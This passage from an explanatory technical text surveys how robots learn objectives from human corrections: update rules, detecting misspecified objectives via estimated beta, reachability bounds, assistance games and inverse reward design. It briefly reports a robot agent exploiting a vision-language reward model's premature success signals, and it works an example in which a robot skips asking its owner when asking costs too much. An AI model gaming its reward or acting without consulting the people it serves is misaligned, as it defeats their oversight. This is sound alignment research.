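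An arm with seven joints is awkward to push precisely. Suppose the coffee arm carries the cup too high, and its owner pushes it down but tilts the cup by accident. Its objective penalises height and tilt, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The arm starts with no weight on height, which is wrong, and a weight of 0.5 on tilt, which is right. With $\alpha = 1$ and invented numbers, the update works out as follows:

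| | Height | Tilt |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Corrected path | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Change | −0.4 | +0.3 |
| Weight before the push | 0 | 0.5 |
| Weight after updating every feature | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Weight after updating one feature | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Updating every feature, which Bajcsy calls all-at-once learning, teaches the arm to carry the cup lower but also reduces the weight it gives to keeping the cup upright. Suppose the arm can now choose between two low paths. One keeps the cup level but is longer, which adds a penalty of 0.2. The other is short but adds 0.6 to the tilt. With the original tilt weight of 0.5, the extra tilt would add a penalty of 0.3, so the arm would keep the cup level. With the new weight of 0.2, the penalty is only 0.12, so the arm tilts the cup. The owner then has to push the arm again to correct a change she didn't intend.

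One-at-a-time learning assumes that each push is meant to change a single feature. The robot picks the feature that changed most and updates only its weight. In the table, that feature is height, so the accidental tilt has no effect. The person can still correct another feature at the next moment.

The rule depends on how the designer scales the features. Bajcsy scales them to be equally sensitive, but if height were in millimetres and tilt in radians, the rule would almost always choose height. The rule also fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the hand had slipped further and raised the tilt by 0.5, the arm would have cut its weight on tilt to zero and learned nothing about height.

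### Results in simulation

Losey and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated point moving in a plane, with a simulated person who pushed it whenever it strayed too far from the desired path. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the objective. They compared the real-time method with a slower one that kept probabilities over two possible objectives. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumed, normalised regret was 0.62 for the real-time method and 0.55 for the slower one. Both did much better than impedance control without learning. The simplifications therefore increased regret only slightly in this test, although the problem was far smaller than controlling a real arm.

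In another simulation, the robot had to learn to keep coffee away from a laptop. The version that learned its objective from the pushes found the desired path after four corrections. Another version only bent its path in the direction of each push, without changing its objective, and it still needed corrections after that point.

The remaining simulation compared the two update rules. When the simulated person pushed perfectly, both rules produced the same behaviour. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards the person's body, the person had to correct the all-at-once robot in 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for the one-at-a-time robot. Many of the extra corrections were needed because the all-at-once robot had mistakenly learned to keep the cup close to the person.

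### Two studies with a real arm

Ten members of the Berkeley community, aged 18 to 34 and all with technical backgrounds, then corrected a real seven-joint arm carrying a cup. In one task the arm had to learn to keep the cup upright, in another to carry it closer to the table, and in a third to avoid the space above a laptop. Each participant tried every task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used impedance control without learning, in varying order.

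The researchers chose the objective for each task, showed participants the desired path, and asked them to make the robot follow it with as little pushing as possible. With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing, and the robot followed the desired path more closely. All three differences were highly significant.

Survey scores on a seven-point scale also favoured learning. The average rose from 1.70 to 5.10 for how well the robot understood what people wanted, and from 1.80 to 4.80 for how well it collaborated. Some of this gap was almost inevitable, because the survey asked whether the robot had learned from corrections and one of the robots couldn't learn. More surprisingly, people did not find the learning robot any more predictable. One participant said a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode". An unexpected change of plan could be a hazard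 if the person's hand is still on the arm.

A further study compared the two update rules with twelve participants, eleven of whom had technical backgrounds. In the simpler task, the arm carried the cup too high but had the right weight on the cup's orientation. In the harder task, the weights on height and orientation were both wrong. The researchers told participants how each rule worked but not how to push the arm.

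One-at-a-time learning produced fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks. In the harder task, its final weights were also significantly closer to the correct ones. In the simpler task, the rule preserved the orientation weight, which was already correct, but was worse at correcting the height weight, possibly because some pushes changed the orientation more than the height, so the rule updated the wrong weight, as in the example of the larger slip.

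People felt that the one-at-a-time robot interpreted their corrections better and gave them less to undo. But they did not push it for less time or with less force, or feel more successful at teaching it. There was also no significant overall difference in how well the arm's actual motion served the objective. So there is stronger evidence that the rule improves what the robot learns than that it improved what the robot did during the study.

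Both studies show that people can convey an objective by pushing a robot, but they don't show that a robot can discover preferences people already have, because the participants were all correcting towards a path they had been shown. The robots were also given the right features from the start, and there were only two or three, all easy to understand. Sessions were short and almost everyone had a technical background, whereas a household robot would be corrected for years by people without one.

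The robot would also get corrections from several people. If one person likes the cup carried low and another likes it high, the update rule will move the same weight up after one person's push and down after the other's, because it has no way to represent two people who want different things.

### What else a correction reveals

Under the update rule, the robot learns nothing from a moment without a push, because the planned and corrected paths are identical. But people watch for a while before they intervene, and their timing may indicate what bothered them. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) use both the correction and the moments before it. They analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it picked up and placed objects.

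The method turns each correction into a set of comparisons. It treats the person's path after the intervention as better than the one the robot had planned. It also assumes that people step in once their dissatisfaction has built up, so it treats each moment before the intervention as slightly worse than the one before. A neural network learns values that fit these comparisons.

Comparing the corrected and planned paths moment by moment worked well for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while the period before the correction was better for predicting when the person would step in. In tuning runs, those predictions were off by an average of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds when the network learned from the corrected path alone. A model that used both kinds of evidence did about as well on each test as a model that used only the better one, and it worked for people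 whose corrections were not in the training data.

The results also raise doubts about the weighted sum in Bajcsy's model. For inferring goals, a weighted sum of features had an error of 1.57, compared with 0.07 for a neural network with the same features, where zero is perfect. But Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control a robot. Every recording they analysed also contained a correction, so the tests do not show whether the method can recognise motion that people see no need to correct.

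The timing of a correction doesn't reveal which object the person cared about. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. Any of these changes could be the reason for the correction. A robot that learns about one feature at a time would pick the one that changed most, which may not be the one that mattered to the person.

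As an alternative to physical corrections, some researchers keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person edit the scene, for instance in extended reality, until the motion becomes acceptable. If the person moves only the virtual laptop, then the laptop's position must be what made the motion unacceptable. In one test, a harmless cup stood beside the laptop. All the models tested associated the danger with the area around both objects when they were given only corrections to the robot's path. When they were given edits that moved the laptop, one model learned to avoid roughly the right area, while the others either marked too wide an area as dangerous or failed to link the danger to the laptop.

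Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections and edits themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users would make equally clear ones. Editing the scene cannot teach a robot to move more slowly or hold the cup differently, because the edit leaves the robot's motion unchanged. They therefore propose editing the scene in addition to pushing the arm.

### Performance or safety

Bajcsy presents this work as part of a broader notion of safety. If a robot does not learn from corrections, a person has to keep it safe by correcting it on every trip. When someone pushes the coffee arm away from the laptop and lets go, the arm returns to its old, dangerous path, and it follows that path again on later trips. If the arm makes ten such trips a day and its owner catches 95 per cent of them, coffee will still pass over the laptop about once every two days. A robot that learns from the push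 corrects the objective that led it over the laptop.

One could reasonably object that this improves performance rather than safety. The studies measured effort, time and closeness to a desired path, but not harm. Several of the lessons, such as how high to carry a cup, are ordinary preferences. The learned weight on avoiding the laptop is also finite, so the robot would still pass over it if the detour were long enough. Nothing limits how many pushes the robot needs, and an accidental tilt can make it more dangerous than before.

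The objection is right that the update rule offers no guarantee. Corrections can still matter for safety, because some failures depend on what a particular person needs, and that person may push the arm before thinking to explain why. But a push, like a refusal of milk, does not show whether it comes from a preference or a need. A designer could have the robot adjust its weights immediately and then ask the person whether it must never pass over the laptop again. If so, the space above the laptop belongs in the failure set.

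A safety filter can also limit the damage when a robot learns something the person didn't mean to teach. If the failure set already includes spilling, an arm that has learned to put less weight on avoiding tilt may propose a tilted path, but the filter will stop it from spilling the coffee. The robot could then learn from clumsy pushes, and its mistakes would slow the task but not damage a nearby laptop.

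How fast the robot learns still matters for hazards that nobody has put in the failure set. In a separate chapter, Bajcsy uses reachability analysis to calculate the earliest time a similar learning rule could reach the right weights. Her example is a robot that watches a person walk through a bookshop and estimates how much they care about avoiding obstacles compared with reaching their goal. If the robot started with a weight of 0.9 on avoiding obstacles, it needed about 4.7 seconds to learn that the true weight was 0.1. If it started at 0.25, it could learn any other weight she considered in under 2.2 seconds. The coffee arm crosses the laptop in one second, so if its starting estimate took several seconds to correct, its owner could not teach it before the cup was over the keyboard.

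## Detecting when the robot has learned the wrong objective

The household robot in Bajcsy's dissertation learned to carry coffee mugs at an angle because it misread corrections. A robot can make that mistake even with a sound update rule. Suppose a coffee-carrying arm's objective has features for the cup's tilt and its distance from a laptop, but none for its height. The owner wants the cup lower, so she pushes it down, and her hand tilts it slightly. The arm can't represent a preference for a lower cup, and tilt is the only feature in its objective that changed, so it infers that she wants the cup tilted. On the next trip, it spills the coffee. Updating only one feature per correction doesn't prevent this, because the arm would still choose tilt.

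Misspecification occurs when the person's true objective lies outside the robot's hypothesis space. Designers can reduce the problem by adding features, but they cannot anticipate everything a person might care about. Bajcsy therefore argues that a robot should be able to detect when it cannot explain what a person did.

### Why uncertainty about the weights is not enough

A cautious designer might have the arm keep a probability for every objective in its hypothesis space instead of a single best estimate. Several learning methods do this, but Bajcsy points out that they still assume one of the objectives is right. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each objective by the probability that objective gave the push, then rescales the results to add up to one, which removes the evidence that all the objectives fit badly. With two objectives, the result is the same whether they gave the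 push probabilities of 2 and 1 per cent or 80 and 40 per cent.

Suppose the arm considers only two objectives the owner might have, tilting the cup or moving it further from the laptop. She can tilt the cup, move it away from the laptop, push it down or leave it alone. Each objective gives a reward of 1 to the action that serves it and 0 to the others, except that pushing down gets 0.2 under the tilt objective because it tilts the cup a little. With the noisily rational model and $\beta$ fixed at 5, a downward push has a probability of 1.8 per cent under the tilt objective and 0.7 per cent under the laptop objective. Neither objective predicts the push well, but the push is 2.7 times as likely under the tilt objective. If the arm starts with even odds, it assigns the tilt objective a probability of 73 per cent after one downward push and 95 per cent after three.

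### Estimating the objective and beta together

Bajcsy's remedy is to stop fixing $\beta$ and to estimate it along with the weights:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w, \beta) \propto P(u^H \mid x;\, w, \beta)\; b(w, \beta)$$

If some objective explains the person's behaviour well, the probability moves to that objective with a high $\beta$. If none does, it moves to low values of $\beta$ for every objective. When $\beta$ is low, the predicted behaviour is nearly the same under every objective, so the push hardly changes the objectives' relative probabilities.

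In the example, $\beta$ is either 0 or 5, with equal probability at the start. When $\beta$ is 0, each of the four actions has a probability of 25 per cent under both objectives. The table gives the resulting probabilities as percentages.

| What the owner does | Tilt objective, β fixed at 5 | Tilt objective, β estimated | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Pushes the cup down once | 73 | 51 | 95 |
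| Pushes the cup down three times | 95 | 50 | over 99.9 |
| Tilts the cup once | 99 | 83 | 34 |
| Tilts the cup twice | over 99.9 | 94 | 12 |

Setting $\beta$ to 0 in effect adds the hypothesis that neither objective predicts the corrections better than chance. After three downward pushes, the arm is almost certain of this, and its belief about what the owner wants has not changed. But the arm also learns more slowly when a correction does fit an objective. It needs two deliberate tilts to become 94 per cent sure of something that a robot with fixed $\beta$ would accept after one.

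Because the meaning of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the weights, Bajcsy restricts every weight vector to length one.

How a robot should respond to a low $\beta$ depends on its job. Bajcsy suggests that a robot working jointly with a person could stop and ask for clarification when the most probable $\beta$ is below a threshold for every objective. A robot that mostly works alone and receives occasional corrections could ignore those it cannot explain. But ignoring a push is risky if the person was trying to protect something they need. An arm that ignores such a push won't learn to tilt the cup, but it will keep carrying the cup along the path the owner tried to change. Asking is safer if the arm can stop without causing another failure.

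### Judging a push in real time

Updating a joint probability over all weights and all values of $\beta$ is too slow to do while someone is pushing the robot's arm. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues observed that a correction about an unknown feature looks irrelevant to the robot, because it is not the best way to achieve any objective in the robot's hypothesis space. The dissertation's faster method measures how irrelevant a correction looks by how much effort the person wasted.

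The robot first works out how the push $u$ changed the features in its objective. It then finds the smallest push, $u^*$, that would have changed them by the same amount. If the person was trying to change those features, the two should be similar. The method treats the probability of the actual push as proportional to $\beta^{k/2} e^{-\beta\lambda(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$, where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push and $\lambda$ is the weight on effort. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives the best estimate:

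$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

For an arm with seven joints and $\lambda = 1$, suppose someone pushes with a strength of 10. If a push of 9.9 would have had the same effect on the known features, $\hat{\beta}$ is about 1.8. If a push of 4 would have been enough, it is about 0.04. In the second case, the person spent most of their effort on something the robot's objective doesn't measure.

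To decide how low is too low, the researchers recorded pushes after telling people which feature to correct, so they knew whether that feature was in the robot's hypothesis space. They fitted one distribution of $\hat{\beta}$ to the explained pushes and another to the unexplained ones. From these distributions the robot derives a number $p$, roughly the probability that its objective can explain a new push, and uses it to scale the weight update:

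$$\hat{w}_{\text{new}} = \hat{w} - \alpha\, p\,\big(\Phi(\xi^H) - \Phi(\xi^R)\big)$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary rule, and the accidental tilt in the earlier example cuts the weight on tilt from 0.5 to 0.2. When $p = 0.05$, the same tilt cuts it only to 0.485.

### Studies with demonstrations and corrections

Bajcsy and her colleagues first tested the idea on recorded demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-joint arm as it moved a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot's hypothesis space contained three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers calculated probabilities for 19 sets of weights and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100.

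When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high $\beta$ for the correct objective. The other two came too close to the laptop. A single good demonstration gave a most probable $\beta$ of about 100, but these two lowered it to about 1 for the whole group, though the robot still identified the right objective. When the researchers instead asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, the probability spread across all the objectives at the lowest values of $\beta$.

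$\beta$ can be low even when no feature is missing. When people lowered the cup gradually towards the table instead of at once, a single demonstration was inconclusive even though the robot had the right feature, and identifying the objective took all 12 demonstrations together. Bajcsy acknowledges that the method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people act. For the coffee arm, a clumsy push to correct tilt and a careful push to correct height could produce the same $\hat{\beta}$.

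Another 12 people then each made single corrections to a robot that did not learn from them. The researchers analysed the same pushes several times, with different features in the robot's hypothesis space. The estimated $\beta$ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Even when the robot lacked that feature, the push changed its other features enough to matter, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things the person did not intend to teach.

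The main study tested learning during the task, with 12 people aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had technical backgrounds. In a two-by-two design, the robot learned with either a fixed $\beta$ or an estimated one, and the feature that people had to correct was either inside or outside its hypothesis space. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Each participant used both learning methods, in random order and without knowing how they worked. The researchers showed participants the desired path so that everyone taught the same objective.

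| Measure | Feature unknown to the robot | Feature known to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (difference in features from the desired path) | Lower with estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| Distance the weights moved during learning | Shorter with estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.1584) |

The robot that estimated $\beta$ did better when it lacked the feature because it changed its objective less. It still could not represent the missing feature, so it did not learn what the person wanted. The results for known features are encouraging, since a method that did not learn would have done badly there. But the study had only 12 people, and the lack of a significant difference does not show that estimating $\beta$ has no downside.

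Participants also felt that the robot with estimated $\beta$ did less unintended learning. Bajcsy reports F(1,7) = 9.15 with p = 0.0046, but those degrees of freedom would give p ≈ 0.019. The result is significant at the 5 per cent level with either p-value. An earlier paper on the same study, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), gives the same F and p without degrees of freedom. There was no significant difference in how well participants thought the robot completed or understood the task.

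### When a wrong objective fits

The test can also fail in the opposite direction. In another part of the demonstration study, people again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but started from a different position. Some of their paths also happened to stay far from the laptop. The robot had a feature for the laptop but none for the person, so it inferred with a high $\beta$ that people wanted the cup kept away from the laptop.

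As long as the laptop stays where it is, a robot with this objective may behave exactly as its owner wants. If she puts the laptop away, the objective no longer steers the arm around her, and the robot may carry hot coffee over her lap. The original demonstration could not have revealed the mistake, because it fits both objectives equally well.

More varied demonstrations can distinguish the two. Other participants took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low $\beta$ for every objective. When the researchers combined all 12, the overall $\beta$ was lower than for a well-explained task, though the laptop objective still had a slight advantage. A robot in a home might have only one person's demonstrations, all made at the same table.

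A related problem arises when the robot has the right feature but people do not pay attention to it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup past a laptop. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes the laptop at varying distances, so the robot cannot tell whether they don't care about the laptop or were too busy with the cup to show that they do.

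Merker and colleagues give each feature its own $\beta_i$, so that the probability of a demonstration depends on the products $\beta_i w_i$. A product near zero can mean that the person gives the feature no weight or that they did not attend to it, and more demonstrations of the same kind cannot distinguish the two. Their robot therefore looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations. It compares this variation with the variation simulated robots produce when they optimise the feature and when they ignore it, and uses a language model to judge which features are likely to matter. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that take this distance into account.

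In simulation and in a user study with a real arm, such targeted questions recovered the person's objective significantly better than random questions or passive data collection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes directing people's attention to the uncertain features when asking them to compare possible robot motions. Both methods start from a given list of features, so neither would reveal that the list is incomplete. A low $\beta$ for every objective can at least suggest that a feature is missing.

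### How quickly a belief can change

Detecting a wrong objective is useful only if it happens in time. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) apply reachability analysis to the learning algorithm to calculate how long learning could take. The state they analyze combines the person's position with the robot's current estimate, so each action the person takes changes both.

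Suppose the arm is deciding between two objectives, starts with even odds and needs to be 95 per cent sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. If no single observation can favour one objective by more than 3 to 1, two observations give odds of at most 9 to 1, and three give at most 27 to 1. The arm therefore needs at least three observations, however clearly the person behaves. If it starts with only a 10 per cent probability on the correct objective, or odds of 1 to 9, it needs at least five.

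The arm's reachable set is the set of beliefs it could hold after a given number of observations. If the arm starts at even odds and each observation can shift those odds by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, then after two observations its probability for the first objective could be anywhere from 10 to 90 per cent.

The best case assumes that the person chooses actions to help the robot learn, and the worst case assumes that they choose actions to delay its learning. A person trying to delay it could keep choosing actions that fit both objectives equally well, and the robot would never learn. Bajcsy and colleagues avoid this by allowing only actions that are reasonably probable under the person's true objective. If every such action favours that objective by at least 1.2 to 1, the coffee arm needs at most 17 observations to go from even odds to 95 per cent confidence. At ten observations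 a second, learning takes between 0.3 and 1.7 seconds. The worst-case figure holds only if the limit on people's actions is accurate, as with a predictive action bound. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) uses a similar calculation to find how long a robot would take to correct a wrong initial belief.

### Four applications

The first application is a self-driving car turning left while an oncoming car may either go straight or turn. The robot car can prepare for both possibilities before committing to one plan, but if it commits before the other driver's intention is clear, it may crash. Bajcsy and colleagues set the moment of commitment to the worst-case time needed to reach 90 per cent confidence about that intention. They compared this with a fixed time of about a third of a second and with a car that prepared for both possibilities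 throughout. The table shows the simulated averages for cars that started with even odds on the two possibilities.

| Planner | Distance left to the goal | Smallest distance between the cars |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares for both throughout | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| Commits after a third of a second | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| Commits after the worst-case learning time | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |

A negative distance means that the cars collided. Waiting for the calculated time let the robot car get closer to its goal than constant caution did, while keeping the average distance positive. The distances varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.77 metres for the calculated time, so the positive average does not show that every run avoided a collision.

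The second application is to the $\beta$ test itself. A robot watches a pedestrian in a bookshop until it is 90 per cent sure that its model does not explain where they are going. When the robot started from even odds, this took at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where the person stood. Detection was fast near the door, because someone who did not want to leave could walk away from it. It was slow in a cramped corner, where every route that avoided the shelves was consistent with heading for the door. It also took longer when the robot started with more confidence in its model. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore recommend more caution around people in tight spaces.

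The same delay could matter on a crowded table. If a person can push the arm carrying the coffee in only one way without knocking something over, the direction of the push gives the robot little evidence of what the person wants. The arm may cross the laptop before the robot has enough evidence that its objective is wrong.

Another use is to generate motion that reveals or hides a person's goal. In a simulated living room with two possible destinations, the most direct route to one of them revealed the goal after 2.05 seconds. A route designed to be informative revealed it after 1.03 seconds, and a zigzagging route designed to deceive revealed it after 3.08 seconds. The deceptive route shows how much a person can delay learning while still choosing actions that are reasonably likely for their goal.

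The remaining application is the bookshop calculation, in which some starting weights on obstacles and goals were much slower to correct than others. Correction was slow when the robot already believed the person was mainly avoiding obstacles. The person had to walk round obstacles before heading for the goal, and the robot treated this as confirmation.

All four applications are simulations with few variables, and tracking the robot's beliefs adds variables to a calculation that already scales badly. Bajcsy and colleagues suggest approximate methods for larger problems, but a learned approximation could be wrong about how quickly the robot learns.

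### Large neural models

The $\beta$ test works best when the hypothesis space is small. With three features, a person could want many things that no combination of weights explains. A neural network with many parameters can represent far more objectives, including one that rewards pushing the cup down only in this room and only at this time of day. Some objective nearly always fits, so the estimated $\beta$ can stay high even when the network has learned the wrong one. Bajcsy calls this a fundamental problem and says that a robot with such a model would need many varied examples to ensure that no single wrong objective could explain them all.

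Fitting the network to some corrections and estimating $\beta$ from others would make the test harder to pass. An objective overfitted to the first set should predict the second badly. This would not reveal the confusion between the laptop and the person's body if the two were close together in both sets. Reachability analysis is harder still to extend, because its state would have to include every network parameter that can change.

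Recent work on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, shows that this problem occurs in practice. Developers use these models to judge from video whether a robot has completed a task, so that they don't have to write the objective by hand. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained on a nut-assembly task with rewards from such a model. The agent never completed the task, even though its predicted reward rose during training. The model often signalled success too early, and the agent learned to exploit those errors.

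*RoboReward* (2026) found similar mistakes in Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed partly to estimate a robot's progress. The model gave 5 out of 5 to a robot that was meant to place a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only 2 out of 5 to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer. A robot that trains on such scores learns the wrong objective, even though the errors are about what happened rather than what a person prefers.

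*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language models can give contradictory rewards to the same motion when someone paraphrases the instruction. A developer could check for this without estimating $\beta$ by describing the coffee task in several equivalent ways and comparing the scores for one recorded trip. If "bring me the coffee without endangering the laptop" and "keep the laptop safe while you bring my coffee" lead to very different scores, at least one score is wrong. Even if the scores agree, the model may be making the same mistake both times.

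## Cooperative games in which only the person knows the objective

A robot that learns only from pushes has to wait for evidence, and it assumes that its owner pushes it to change its current path, not to teach it something for later. The robot and its owner could both do better if each took the other into account. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the situation as a game in which a person and a robot share one payoff that only the person knows. Researchers now often call this an assistance game.

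Assistance games take their original name from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers an objective from watching someone act. A robot using the older method might watch its owner make coffee every morning and learn to seek coffee for itself, which wouldn't help the owner. In an assistance game, the robot always aims to raise the owner's payoff. The older method also assumes that people act as if no robot were watching, which limits what the robot can learn. For example, someone who makes coffee quickly and silently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is.

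### The definition in full

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of states $x$, which both players can observe
- a set of actions for each player, $u^H$ for the human and $u^R$ for the robot
- a rule $T(x' \mid x, u^H, u^R)$ that gives the probability of each next state
- a set $\Theta$ of possible objectives $\theta$
- a payoff function $R(x, u^H, u^R; \theta)$, which both players share
- a probability distribution $P_0(x_0, \theta)$ over starting states and objectives
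- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which can make later payoffs count for less

Chance first draws a starting state and an objective from $P_0$. The person sees the objective and the robot does not, but both know $P_0$. At each step both choose an action, see what the other did, and earn the same payoff. The best pair of policies maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t, u^H_t, u^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

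For the coffee arm, $\theta$ could be the weight on the time the arm spends above the laptop, and the person's actions could include pushing, speaking and doing nothing. The robot's policy can depend on past states and actions but not on the payoffs, because these could reveal the objective.

Games with private information are usually very hard to solve, because each player has to reason about what the other has seen. Here $\theta$ is the only private information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a single planner can solve the game as a partially observable Markov decision process, the kind of problem that Losey and colleagues had to simplify for their robot arm. There is one hidden state for each combination of world state and objective, so 1,000 world states and three objectives give 3,000 hidden states. The robot doesn't need to remember the whole history, since some optimal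 pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief about $\theta$.

This solution assumes that the two players can agree on a joint plan before the person learns the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

### Why teaching and asking pay

In one example, a person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each while a robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each on its own. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, and the robot initially considers every $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

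Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the person likes staples slightly more. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would then infer a preference for staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. In the best joint play, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. She teaches the robot only because its batch counts towards her payoff.

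Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task with 500 random objectives. A demonstrator who ignored the robot went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who planned the demonstration to teach the robot could visit several rewarding places, and the robot performed significantly better afterwards.

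The shared payoff can also make it worthwhile for the robot to ask. Suppose the arm again assigns a 90 per cent probability to its owner not caring about the laptop and 10 per cent to her giving it a weight of 2.5. Its expected cost is 1.05 for the direct path and 1.3 for the detour. If it asks first, it can take the direct path at a cost of 0.8 nine times in ten and the detour otherwise, for an average of 0.85 before counting the interruption. It should therefore ask if interrupting her adds less than 0.2 to the cost. If it adds more, the best policy is to carry the coffee over the laptop without asking, despite the 10 per cent chance that she minds.

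*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) objects that the game's definition does not address the important difficulty of communicating the person's objective to the robot. In an efficient solution, the person might send $\theta$ to the robot, after which both could use ordinary reinforcement learning. But people can rarely state their objectives as a list of weights.

### People who teach and robots that expect it

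*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates et al., 2017) replaces the perfectly rational person with a noisily rational one. The person is pedagogic, which means she considers what the robot will learn from her action. The robot is pragmatic, which means it interprets her action as the choice of someone who knows the robot is learning.

Let $b$ be the robot's belief about the objective, and let $Q(x, b, u^H, u^R; \theta)$ be the total payoff the pair can expect after a given pair of actions. The person sees the robot's action before choosing her own, with probabilities

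$$\pi^H(u^H \mid x, b, u^R; \theta) \propto e^{\beta Q(x, b, u^H, u^R; \theta)}$$

The robot uses these probabilities to update its belief:

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(u^H \mid x, b, u^R; \theta)\; b(\theta)$$

It then chooses the action with the highest expected $Q$, averaged over the objectives it considers possible and the person's likely responses. The value of an action is the immediate payoff plus the discounted value of what follows:

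$$Q(x, b, u^H, u^R; \theta) = R(x, u^H, u^R; \theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q(x', b', u^{H\prime}, u^{R\prime}; \theta)\big]$$

These equations are circular because the person's choice depends on $Q$, which depends on how the robot will update its belief, which depends on how the person chooses. The solution is a fixed point, where the robot's interpretation matches the person's reasons for acting. Fisac and colleagues compute this fixed point for each step, working backwards from the end of the task.

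They illustrate the result with a person who wants soup and a robot that initially believes she wants salad. The salad needs spinach, and the soup must not contain any. At one point the person waits when she could add spinach. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot starts 90 per cent sure of salad, $\beta$ is 5, and the right choice is 1 unit better than the wrong one under either recipe. Someone who wanted salad would have a 0.7 per cent chance of waiting, compared with 99.3 per cent for someone who wanted soup. After seeing her wait, the robot is 94 per cent sure she wants soup.

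A robot using standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as though the robot already knew the recipe. Under that assumption, someone who wanted salad might also wait and leave the spinach to the robot. In the example, this robot never infers the right recipe, even though the person does exactly the same things.

Fisac and colleagues then computed the probability of cooking the right meal when there were four recipes, all equally likely at first:

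| Simulated person | Standard inverse reinforcement learning | Pragmatic robot and pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

The people were all simulated and behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot assumed. Real human-robot pairs could also settle on different conventions. Fisac and colleagues describe a person who can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object. Matching the colours works, and so does swapping them, as long as both players follow the same convention. Similarly, an owner who stands still while the arm approaches the laptop might mean "carry on" or "I'm waiting for you to notice", and the arm will misread her if it assumes the wrong convention.

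Solving these games also remains difficult in general. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) made larger cooking games solvable but describes its method as still far from handling the high-dimensional, continuous real world.

### Treating a written objective as evidence

Writing down an objective is also a human action, and a robot can interpret it in context. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers have particular situations in mind when they write an objective. If the coffee arm's designer pictured only tables without laptops, her objective may contain no penalty for passing over one. Any penalty would have produced the same behaviour on the tables she pictured, so its absence is no evidence of what she wanted, but a robot that took the objective literally would conclude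 that laptops don't matter.

The method assumes that designers tend to write objectives that work well in the situations they considered. If $\tilde{w}$ is the written set of weights, $w$ the true one, and $\tilde{\Phi}$ the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde{w}$ would produce in those situations, then

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w) \propto e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde{\Phi}}$$

Here the weights $w$ define a reward, and $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing objectives. Applying Bayes' rule to the written objective gives a belief about $w$. The exact calculation is impractical because it requires solving a planning problem for every objective the designer might have written. One approximation treats the written objective as $\beta$ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

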